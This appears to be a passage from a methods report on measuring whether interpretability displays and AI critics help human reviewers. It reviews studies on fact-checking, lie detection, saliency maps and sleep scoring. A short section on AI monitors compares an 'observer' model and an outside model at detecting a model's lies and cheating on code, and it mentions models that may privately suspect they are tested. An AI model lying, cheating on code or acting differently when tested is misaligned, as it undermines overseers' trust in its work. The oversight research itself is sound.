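Hidden behaviours and rules that researchers train into a model may be as unrepresentative as planted errors. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on naturally occurring behaviour instead.

In one case, a model called Gemma explained a short program that picks random numbers. It gave the range of values returned by one line as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The error apparently came from the misleading names of the program's two inputs, "max" and "min". Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b".

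Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases by editing prompts and counting how often the behaviour changed. They then showed an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The baseline agent saw only the conversation. Other agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

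None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with agents from three developers, and after considerable effort to improve how the agents used the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

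By contrast, the same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models that researchers specially trained. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that special training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the conversation, so they stand out in a tool's output. The cause of a natural error is often visible in the text, like the word "max", and a list of active concepts doesn't single it out. This explanation seems plausible. If it is right, the tools would probably help less with ordinary discharge letters, where most errors are probably natural.

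The baseline here was in effect reading only, since the agent couldn't edit the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid this because they had obtained the right answers that way. But anyone with access to the model can do it at work, so even if a tool had improved the predictions, it might still have been less useful than trying the edit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test stands in for harder questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested.

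### The same monitor, ahead or level

How a black-box baseline gives its answer can matter as much as the information it is given. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an "observer", which shares the weights of the model it monitors and answers questions about that model's behaviour, with an outside model that reads only the transcript. The tasks included spotting both lies and cheating on code, and no human reviewers took part.

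When both answered immediately, the observer's area under the ROC curve was 0.907 and the outside model's was 0.828, which suggests that sharing weights is an advantage. When both reasoned first and then stated a probability, the areas were 0.823 and 0.822, so sharing weights appeared to make no difference. The observer did worse when it reasoned, possibly because a stated percentage is a cruder score than the one the researchers extracted from its immediate answers.

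To check whether the observer's training explained its lead, the researchers trained two other models on the same data. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that access to the model's internals helps. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the two trained models may have been weak monitors. The observer's lead of about 0.08 over the outside model is a safer estimate of the benefit of access to internals, and it applies only to immediate answers.

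### The tool without the reviewer

If a tool's warnings catch 50 errors without a doctor and 60 with one, the doctor is contributing. Adding a doctor can also reduce the number of errors caught.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 members of the public to each judge whether ten short accounts of events, such as a car accident or an operation, were truthful. People had written the accounts, and half were deceptive. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The researchers set its accuracy at 89% for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group its figure.

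The table gives areas under the ROC curve.

| Lie detector | Detector alone | People who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% accurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People using the good detector did clearly worse than the detector alone. With the poor detector, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Participants were especially reluctant to accept verdicts of "lie". On a 100-point scale, they moved these towards the truthful end by 19 points on average, but moved verdicts of "truth" towards the deceptive end by only about five. They moved the most confident "lie" verdicts furthest, though a verdict near the end of the scale also has more room to move.

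The study had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the advice helped. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary people could hardly tell lies from truth, which would mean an area of about 0.5. If these participants were typical, the good detector helped them a great deal, but they still did worse than if they had copied it. Comparing them only with unaided people would suggest that the detector was a success, but would miss that human review made the results worse.

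A study should report the tool's own score on the same letters, so that readers can see whether reviewers are ignoring good warnings. A high score for the tool alone doesn't mean that a hospital should remove its doctors. In the detector experiment, the researchers decided in advance how often the detector would be right, and participants had no information that could reveal its mistakes. A doctor has the patient's record, may have examined the patient, and can correct the letter, which a warning can't do.

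Getting this score takes no reviewer time, since the tool can process the letters by itself. The score for accepting every letter takes none either, because it can be calculated from the list of errors. Four of the six comparisons in the first table therefore need only three groups of doctors, one with normal tools, one with a critic and one with the interpretability tool. A sham group is the next one to add.

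### How much room is there for help?

Accepting every letter is a useful baseline, even though it seems crude, because people don't always beat it. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who discussed questions with GPT-3.5 would have scored slightly higher by accepting all its initial answers. Guo and colleagues use a version of this baseline to calculate the most an explanation could help.

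The method requires a payoff for each decision. Suppose the hospital's payoff is −10 for a missed error and −1 for a false alarm. An ideal reviewer, who makes perfect use of everything in the letter and the record, might make no mistakes.

| Reviewer | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, accept every letter | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Unaided doctors | 65 | 95 | 745 |
| Doctors with the interpretability tool | 40 | 95 | 495 |
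| Ideal reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues define three quantities from scores like these. The *theoretic value* is the gap between the ideal reviewer's score and the score from taking the best single action in every case. Here that action is to accept every letter, since flagging them all would lose 1,900, so the theoretic value is 1,000. If this value is small, no explanation can help much and the task is a poor choice for a study.

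The *human-complementary value* is the gain still available beyond what people already know, measured as the gap between the ideal reviewer and someone who makes the best use of the unaided doctors' verdicts alone. With these penalties, that person would follow the verdicts, so the gap is 745 units. The *behavioural value* is the improvement when real people get the explanation, which is 745 − 495 = 250 units, or about a third of the available gain.

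That share depends on what the ideal reviewer could do. If the record lacks the facts needed to catch 20 of the errors, even an ideal reviewer would lose 200 units. The largest possible improvement on the doctors would then be only 545 units, and the tool would have achieved 46% of it.

The framework also includes a proof that an explanation can't help the ideal reviewer. The explanation is computed from the model's input and output, so someone who has both, and knows exactly how they relate to the truth, learns nothing from it. The same applies to activations, which follow from the input and the fixed weights. Explanations can still help real people, who don't know how the model's errors arise or overlook information they already have. How much they help therefore depends on the reviewers.

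The reanalysis suggests that measuring people's unaided performance first can help predict a tool's effect. In the hotel review experiment, unaided people captured about a fifth of the theoretical value, and explanations raised their accuracy. In a second experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations in that experiment contained little that people hadn't already worked out and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

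Guo and colleagues also applied the method to features from a sparse autoencoder. Qwen3-14B, an AI model standing in for the human reviewer, judged whether a small model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information needed for the task, but showing them to Qwen3-14B raised its accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five raised it by 4. Like the AI auditor, Qwen3-14B missed most of the accuracy gain that the features made possible.

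### What AI agents don't show about experts

Researchers use agents because an agent can audit the same model 16 times, starting fresh each time, whereas a person who has learned the hidden behaviour can't try again. But experiments with agents don't show whether interpretability tools help human experts, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate the benefit.

Tools might help people more than they help agents. A strong language model may infer from a conversation much of what a tool would reveal about another language model, while a doctor who knows little about such models has more to learn from the tool. People might also handle vague clues better than the auditor that missed the cheating. But an agent can read hundreds of feature labels without getting tired, which a doctor with 32 seconds per letter has no time to do.

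Experts may also trust a tool differently than agents do. Agents sometimes failed to call a tool, which can't happen if warnings appear automatically beside the text. But experts might dismiss correct warnings, as Loconte's participants did, or stop reading sentences that have no warning.

The tasks also differ. The agents identified a model's hidden behaviour or predicted its decisions, but none had to judge whether a finished document contained an error. Their success rates are therefore not detection rates or false alarm rates, and an agent's score with chat alone is no substitute for an unaided expert's score.

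Agents can still help researchers choose which tools to test with experts and spot a weak black-box baseline before they recruit any doctors. It would be useful to give agents the same letters and tools in every study with experts. If the agents repeatedly ranked the tools in the same order as the doctors did, researchers could rely more on a cheap test with agents to judge the next tool.

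## How should the baseline study be run?

Radiologists already use software that marks suspicious spots on scans, much as an interpretability display might mark suspicious sentences in a discharge letter. In the United States, makers of some of these programs, including ones that look for breast cancer on mammograms, must show that the software improves radiologists' performance. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how to test this. Its recommendations aren't binding and concern images, but most also suit a study of doctors checking letters.

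Researchers who study people using language models have fewer established rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines, drawn largely from fields with long experience of randomized trials. Nobody has yet tested whether following all of them makes studies better.

### Choosing the doctors and the letters

The doctors in the study should resemble the doctors who would use the tool. The FDA warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent other readers. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers shouldn't be participants in their own study. It also cites well-known comparisons between people and algorithms that don't report how many people took part. In one image classification study, the "human performance" came from a single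 person.

The letters should come from the model version that the hospital uses. Researchers can avoid picking out interesting letters by taking every letter from a set period. They can then add faulty letters to save reading time, although doctors may become more suspicious if they notice. The FDA permits this but advises against choosing cases by how well the software does on them. Most planted errors won't work here, because the display uses activations from when the model wrote the letter, before the error was added.

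Before the reviews begin, a separate panel of doctors lists the errors, and the researchers write down the rule for adding any that reviewers find later.

The panel's work may take more hours than the main reviews. If 5% of letters contain an error, the panel has to read 2,000 letters to find 100 faulty ones. Two members spending five minutes each on every letter would need 333 hours between them. In the worked example below, the main reviews take 168 doctors about 175 hours in total.

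Before the main study, a few doctors who won't take part in it should try the whole procedure to check that the instructions are clear and the display loads quickly. Everyone in the study should also practise on letters that aren't in the test.

### Setting the success margin

Before the study starts, researchers should publish a plan that names one main outcome and the smallest improvement that would matter. If they choose the outcome after seeing the results, they can nearly always find some measure on which the tool did well, such as dose errors caught by junior doctors.

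Suppose the hospital will pay for the display only if it raises the detection rate by at least 5 percentage points and the false alarm rate by no more than 5. The plan could require the whole 95% confidence interval for each change to meet its limit. A one-point gain in detection would then never count as a success, however many doctors took part.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05, because early studies set precedents for a young field. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. With the stricter threshold, detecting an improvement from 45% to 60% takes 56 experts per group instead of 33.

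*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded, after a trial run with volunteers, that statistical power and hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. It favors describing in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

A hospital deciding whether to buy a display does need one, so that argument doesn't apply here. The description is still useful because, if the display doesn't help, screen recordings could show whether doctors ignored the warnings or read them and drew the wrong conclusion.

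### Separate groups or the same doctors twice

In the simplest design, each doctor works either with or without the tool. In a crossover design, every doctor does both, and half start with the tool. Comparing each doctor with herself takes far fewer doctors, as radiology studies have found.

A doctor who sees the same letter twice may remember the error. The FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions. The emergency physicians in Seoul had a washout period of one hour, which is far too short. Doctors can also read different letters in each session, as long as the researchers assign the letters at random.

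Doctors also get better with practice, but a crossover design can account for this. In this example, the display adds 15 points, and practice adds four in the second session.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Normal tools, 45% | Display, 64% |
| Group B | Display, 60% | Normal tools, 49% |

The averages are 47% with normal tools and 62% with the display, so the measured uplift is still 15 points.

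The design fails if doctors learn something from the display that they keep using without it. Suppose group B learns from the display's warnings that the model often lists drugs the patient has stopped taking, and then catches 57% of errors with normal tools instead of 49%. The normal-tools average rises to 51%, so the uplift appears to be only 11 points. A longer washout may not help, because doctors who have forgotten a letter after four weeks can still remember what kind of mistake to look for.

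The FDA also describes a sequential design for software meant as a second check. The reader gives a verdict without help, then immediately sees the software's marks and may change her mind. This compares the same person on the same case a minute apart, so very little else varies. But the second look gives her more time, and she may be less careful at first because she knows help is coming. To discourage such carelessness, the FDA suggests withholding the marks on some randomly chosen cases and telling the reader that they are withheld only after her first verdict.

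In a sequential design, doctors read the whole letter before the marks appear, so the study can't show whether they would read the unmarked sentences less carefully with a display. This design suits a tool that doctors would consult after finishing a letter, but not one that shows warnings as they read.

For an interpretability display, separate groups seem safest. Researchers can recover some of the efficiency of a crossover by first having every doctor review a short set of letters with normal tools. If doctors' scores in this session have a correlation of 0.5 with their later scores, adjusting for the first scores removes about a quarter of the variance between doctors. Nobody has used the display yet, so it can't affect the first scores. This set can even contain planted errors, since the display isn't being tested on it.

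### Keeping the groups alike

Researchers should assign doctors to groups at random, separately within each level of seniority and experience with AI. Otherwise one group could end up with most of the senior doctors by chance. Researchers should record seniority and experience with AI before the assignment, because doctors who have used the display for an hour may describe that experience differently.

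All groups should work during the same weeks, with fixed versions of the model, critic and display. Their screens should be identical except for the help. If the display group also sees the patient's record next to the letter, while the other groups have to open it in another window, the study can't show whether doctors benefited from the warnings or the layout.

Doctors in the unaided group may paste a letter into a chatbot if nobody stops them, and many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the results. Researchers can block or log such use, and should report how often it happened. The main analysis should keep all doctors in their assigned groups, including those who ignored the display. Leaving out those who ignored it would compare the most diligent display users with everyone in the other group.

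The software should record how long each doctor spends on each letter, excluding breaks. The scorers should not know which group each comment came from, so someone should remove phrases such as "as the warning says" before scoring begins.

### A worked example with three groups

The hospital recruits 168 doctors and randomly assigns 56 to each of three groups. All three have their normal working tools. The first group gets nothing else, the second also gets a critique from a second model, and the third gets the interpretability display instead of the critique. Each doctor reviews 50 letters, ten of which contain one error each, and gives a verdict and a confidence rating for every letter. The letters come from a pool of 100 faulty and 400 correct ones, so five or six doctors in each group see any given letter.

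The results in the table are invented. The last three rows apply them to 2,000 ordinary letters with 100 errors, where a doctor spends another five minutes on each letter she flags.

| | Normal tools | Plus critic | Plus display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| False alarms | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| Average time per letter | 60 seconds | 90 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Errors caught if false alarms were 5% | 45% | 47% | 56% |
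| Letters flagged out of 2,000 | 140 | 293 | 174 |
| Expert hours for 2,000 letters | 45 | 74 | 56 |
| Extra errors caught per extra hour | – | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The display raises detection by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 23 if the correlation within each doctor is 0.1. Its effect on false alarms is between −2 and +4 points. It therefore meets both of the hospital's limits. The critic raises detection by 12 to 28 points, but it also raises false alarms by 3 to 11 points, so it doesn't meet the limit on false alarms.

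The critic group caught the most errors, but mostly because its doctors flagged more letters. The fourth row corrects for this by using the equal-width model to estimate how many errors each group would catch if it flagged 5% of the correct letters. At that rate, the critic adds 2 points and the display adds 11. Researchers can also get these figures from the confidence ratings by finding the threshold that gives each group that 5% rate.

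The matched figures are less certain than the others because they also depend on the false alarm rates. By a rough calculation, the display's 11-point advantage could be anywhere from −2 to +24 points. The study is good evidence that doctors catch more errors with the display, but weaker evidence that they are better at telling faulty letters from correct ones. The FDA recommends taking detection and false alarm rates from readers' actual decisions, so the matched figure should appear beside the raw rates.

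The last row divides the additional errors by the additional hours. With the display, doctors catch 15 more errors in 11 more hours. With the critic, they catch 20 more in 29 more hours, many of them spent checking false alarms. If the hospital can't spare 11 more hours, it can't use either tool.

Some of the benefit may come from reading more slowly. By Koopman's search formula, doctors who catch 45% of errors in 60 seconds would catch about 53% in 75 seconds without the display. That would account for about half of the display's 15-point gain. The best way to find out is to have a fourth group spend 75 seconds per letter with normal tools.

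The same protocol works for a code review tool, with some changes. Tests can replace much of the panel's work, reviewers need to be able to run the code, and each item will take far longer to review than a letter.

### A baseline that went out of date

A series of experiments at Google DeepMind shows why the groups have to work at the same time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

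The participants were crowd workers, not domain experts, and they could search the web, as fact-checkers normally do. The results are accuracies rather than detection rates because they count both the false sentences people caught and the true ones they accepted.

In the first wave, 475 people working without AI help judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%, although an appendix gives 84.7%. An AI rater scored 87.7%. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and reasoned to a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

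On the 280 sentences where that confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, higher than either alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

The second wave tested nine forms of help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. It compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and one group had no help. The table shows individual accuracy on the same 280 sentences for five of the groups.

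| What people saw | All sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Its search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Its search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

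The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and doesn't appear in the paper. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Those who saw only search results and quotes did better when the AI's verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues conclude that showing evidence without a verdict encourages people to trust the AI to the right degree.

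This seems plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Of nine forms of help, only quotes produced a statistically significant increase in overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If all nine were useless, there would still be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would appear to work at the usual threshold. In a similar experiment that offered a bonus for accuracy, people with quotes scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

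All nine forms of help also made people slower. Search results alone took the longest, even though they hardly improved accuracy.

The third wave used the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Without help, they scored 82.7% on the full set, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. Quotes no longer made a clear difference. Workers who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, did worse than those with no help.

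| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | |
|---|---|
| No help, second wave | 67.3% |
| No help, third wave | 74.1% |
| All of the AI's output, third wave | 70.0% |

In Jain and colleagues' third wave, the full output lowered accuracy by about four points compared with the unaided group. If they had skipped that group and used the old baseline, the full output would have seemed to raise accuracy by nearly three points.

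In the best combined result, people judged the sentences the AI was unsure about, with quotes to help them, and the AI judged the rest. This scored 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But these scores aren't directly comparable, because the unaided verdicts came from the first wave and the aided ones came later, from a pool that included people with practice. When all groups worked at the same time in the third wave, the scores were 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without.

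Jain and colleagues attribute the higher baseline mainly to practice. They also describe the third-wave workers as higher performing, so some of the rise may reflect who took part. Carry-over may have contributed too, because some of the unaided workers had probably used the AI's help in earlier experiments and may have learned from it. Slower work may be another reason. People judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third, although three of the four third-wave groups had help that slowed them down. Whatever the reason, the old baseline was too low for these workers.

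### When to measure again

A new model is the clearest reason to repeat the study. In the RLHF study, further training of the same model was enough to make its errors much harder to catch. A hospital that switches models can't assume that its doctors will catch the new model's errors as often as they caught the old one's.

If only the mix of errors has changed, the hospital may not need a new study. Researchers who reported a catch rate for each type of error can reweight those rates to match the new mix, as in the earlier example of wrong numbers and omissions. This doesn't work if a new type of error has appeared or if errors of the same type have become harder to spot.

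A study also needs a new baseline when the reviewers change, when the same reviewers have had months of practice, or when their normal working tools change. For example, if the hospital's record system starts to highlight allergies, doctors will probably catch more missing allergies without any other help.

The rate can change because of the letters or the doctors. To tell which, researchers can keep some of the original letters unpublished and mix them with new ones in a later session, for doctors who haven't seen them. If doctors catch 45% of the errors in the old letters, as before, but only 30% in the new ones, the new errors are probably harder to catch. If they catch 30% in both, the doctors or their working conditions have probably changed.

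Reusing letters to test a tool is riskier, because developers may adjust the tool to do well on those letters. The FDA encourages testing retrained software on new cases, but new readers may be enough if only the appearance of the marks has changed. When a company reuses cases, the FDA recommends keeping them away from the software's developers, logging every use and limiting how often each case is used.

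Once the display is in use, the hospital could keep an unaided group by hiding the display for a small random share of letters. The panel would check a random sample of letters from both groups. This takes some panel time every month, but it gives a current baseline from the hospital's own doctors. If the study found that the display prevents serious harm, though, hiding it would be hard to justify.

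### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a report should give the number of participants in the human baseline, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. A developer without a human baseline is supposed to explain why.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a template for stating the result in one sentence. For the worked example, the sentence would be roughly "Among hospital doctors checking discharge letters, access to the display raised the share of errors caught by 15 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 23), compared with normal working tools, in a single session." Claims about other models, other hospitals or months of use would need more evidence.

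Researchers studying an interpretability tool should report the items in the checklist below, along with the working conditions listed earlier, such as time limits and prevalence.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Number, qualifications and recruitment, and how many dropped out of each group |
| Outputs | Model version, how researchers chose the outputs, and whether the errors were natural or planted |
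| Reference standard | Who listed the errors, when, how often they agreed, and the rule for additions |
| Detection | What a reviewer had to do to get credit, and who scored it without knowing the groups |
| Groups | What each group could use, with versions of the critic and display |
| Assignment | Separate groups or crossover, any washout period, the method of randomisation, and the dates when each group worked |
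| Plan | Where and when researchers published it, the main outcome, the success margin and any departures |
| Rates | Detection and false alarm rates for each group, with confidence intervals, by type and severity of error |
| Matched comparison | Detection at the same false alarm rate, and how researchers calculated it |
| Time | Reading time and follow-up time for each group |
| Actual use | How many reviewers ignored the tool, and how many unaided reviewers used AI anyway |
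| Harm | Types of error that reviewers caught less often with the tool than without it |
| Interests | Who paid for the study, and whether they built or sell the tool |
| Expiry | Which changes in the model, errors, reviewers or working tools would call for a new baseline |

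## What have studies with an unaided group found about explanations and model internals?

A few studies have tested whether human reviewers catch more errors when they see some of a model's internals, or have tested something similar. The results are mixed, and the reliability of each depends largely on the study's comparison group.

"Unaided" has two meanings in these studies. Some unaided groups answered the questions without seeing the model's answers, and their results show whether the AI helps. Others judged the model's answers without an explanation, and only their results give an unassisted detection rate.

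### Highlights from inside a language model

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 crowd workers check answers to questions about short passages. The workers were not experts, but the passage always contained the right answer. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Most answers came from BERT, a language model with 335 million parameters that is tiny and old by current standards.

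Some groups saw a saliency map, which highlights the words that most influenced the model's answer. The researchers calculated two kinds of map from the model's internals. One used integrated gradients, which measure how strongly the answer depends on the model's representation of each word. The other used conservative LRP, which works backwards through the model's layers and divides the credit for the answer among the words. Other groups saw highlights or explanations from people, explanations from ChatGPT, or simpler aids such as a quoted sentence. Two groups saw the answers with no explanation, so this study has a true unaided baseline.

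The paper's tables give only the total number of correct judgments for each group. Across all groups, people wrongly rejected 5% of the right answers and caught 52% of the wrong ones. The last column below shows each group's estimated detection rate, assuming that every group wrongly rejected 5% of the right answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Judged correctly | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
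|---|---|---|
| *First set of questions* | | |
| Nothing | 79% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% | 67% |
| Conservative LRP | 73% | 50% |
| Highlights made by people | 72% | 49% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 72% | 49% |
| *Second set of questions* | | |
| Nothing | 73% | 50% |
| Explanations written by people | 77% | 59% |
| ChatGPT's explanations | 68% | 40% |
| A supporting sentence from the passage | 68% | 40% |

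The best saliency map added two correct judgments out of 120. No difference in accuracy within either set was statistically significant. With only 15 or 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Even if all judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for integrated gradients would run from about −8 to +12 percentage points. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect or rule out the slight effects typical in this field.

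One of their examples shows how highlights can mislead. The model was asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the passage, his son gave him the title Khagan, and he was also "posthumously declared" the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the map highlighted "posthumously declared". Those words match the question, so the map may reassure a reader, but it doesn't show that the model mistook an honour for a title.

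The quoted sentences didn't help here, although quotes did seem to help people in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. A likely reason is that the fact-checkers' quotes came from web pages they hadn't read, while these participants already had the whole passage in front of them.

### Sleep specialists with and without help

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. Sleep scorers read overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals, and mark each arousal, a brief disruption of sleep that helps doctors diagnose sleep disorders. The AI was a neural network that analyzes these signals, not a language model.

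In two of the four conditions, the scorers first marked a recording by themselves and then revised their marks with the AI's suggestions. In the other two, they had the suggestions from the start. Each timing had a "black-box" version with only the suggestions and a "white-box" version that added explanations, including the AI's confidence and plots of the signals that had contributed most to each suggestion. The researchers computed the plots with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, so the plots drew on the model's internals.

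The manual pass gives an unaided baseline for finding arousals in a recording, not for catching a model's errors. The baseline also depends on which of two reference standards is used. One was the marks a clinician had made on the same recording in routine work, taken from the dataset used to train and test the AI. The other was a consensus of the clinician's marks and the participants' own unaided marks. The table combines the black-box and white-box revisions for the eight scorers.

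| | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Against the clinician's marks* | | | |
| Arousals found | 36% | 55% | 81% |
| Share of marks that are real | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| *Against the consensus* | | | |
| Arousals found | 67% | 84% | 96% |
| Share of marks that are real | 52% | 44% | 35% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

F1 combines the detection rate D and the share of marks that are real, R:

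F1 = 2DR / (D + R)

The AI helped a great deal when scorers were judged against the clinician's marks. When they were judged against the consensus, the average scorer found about 13 more arousals with the AI but also added about 34 false marks, so F1 didn't change. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers couldn't reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones.

Both standards are biased, in opposite directions. The AI had learned from clinicians at the same hospital, so agreeing with it tends to bring a scorer closer to the clinician's marks. The consensus favours the scorers' unaided work because that work helped to create it. An arousal counted only if at least two people had marked it, so if the AI found one that everyone had overlooked, a scorer who accepted it was recorded as making a false alarm. An independent panel could have settled such cases, but probably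 not easily, because the experts disagreed so much. The clinician had marked 160 arousals in the two recordings, while the consensus contained 76. Agreement between scorers was also very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, compared with 0.38 for the raters of teaching videos.

The study also had no group that reviewed the recording a second time without help, so the scorers may have found some of the extra arousals just because they went over it again. They mostly used the second pass to add marks, and only one of the eight deleted any with black-box help.

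### Did the explanations help the scorers?

Both the white-box and black-box versions include the AI's suggestions, so only a comparison between them shows what the explanations added. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when help came after the manual pass. That figure is a comparison of ratios, not of the scorers' own results.

| Help after a manual pass | White-box | Black-box |
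|---|---|---|
| Scorers' F1 with AI | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| AI's F1 alone | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Scorers divided by AI | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The ratio of 0.90 is 30% higher than 0.69, but the scorers' F1 was only about 13% higher. The rest of the difference comes from the AI's worse performance in the white-box condition. Each condition used a recording from a different patient, and every scorer saw the same patient in the same condition. The researchers used ratios to adjust for this, but a scorer can get a high ratio just because the AI did badly. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without them (0.58), but the ratio was still higher with explanations.

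It would be fairer to compare each scorer's revised marks with her own unaided marks on the same recording. Kraft and colleagues did this for the total number of arousals, which matters most for diagnosis. On a scale where 1 is a perfect count, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with explanations and from 0.73 to 0.78 without them. The confidence intervals for both gains include zero, so it isn't clear that either version improved the count, or that explanations caused the larger gain.

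The choice of patients also makes it hard to judge when help should appear. On average, scorers undercounted arousals by about 24 percentage points less when they worked alone first than when they had help from the start. People may check more independently before they see an AI's answer, but differences between the patients could also explain the result. The conditions with help from the start had no manual pass, so they can't be used to measure uplift.

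Sessions with explanations took much longer than sessions with black-box help. When scorers had help from the start, the median session took 18 minutes with black-box help and 36 with explanations. When they worked alone first, the medians were 38 and 66 minutes. The instructions required scorers to engage with the explanations, and scorers got faster with practice, so explanations might take less time in routine use.

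### Explanations written by the model

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clearer benefit, but from text alone. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered four of the ten wrongly. Four groups of 20 saw the model's answer, either alone or with one kind of help.

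| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the model's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanation had only made them more trusting or more suspicious, one of those figures should have fallen. The explanation therefore seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because it gave them a written argument to check.

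The rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is 38 corrections instead of 22, out of 80 chances in each group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5 to 35 percentage points, treating the judgments as independent. But there were only four wrong answers, so a different four might give quite a different result. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy. One is probably a mistake, so the reported significance for corrections isn't reliable.

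To get credit, a student had to reject the wrong answer and choose the right one, which is stricter than just noticing an error. Some of the gain may have come from students who would have doubted the wrong answer anyway but needed the explanation to find the right one.

The students who saw only the model's answer are a suitable baseline for measuring what the explanation added. But no group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether seeing its answers helped or harmed the students' performance. The answer-only group scored 48.5%, less than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every model answer. If similar students scored 70% without the model, the explanation would have done little more than offset the harm from seeing the model's answers, but if they scored 40%, the model and its explanation together would have been very useful.

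In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues did include an unaided group. They gave 100 students visual puzzles in which they picked the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The researchers had drawn some of the puzzles from ones that most people in an earlier experiment got wrong, which lowers the unaided score and makes the benefit of AI look larger. The AI alone scored 60%, so having a student review its answers added almost nothing.

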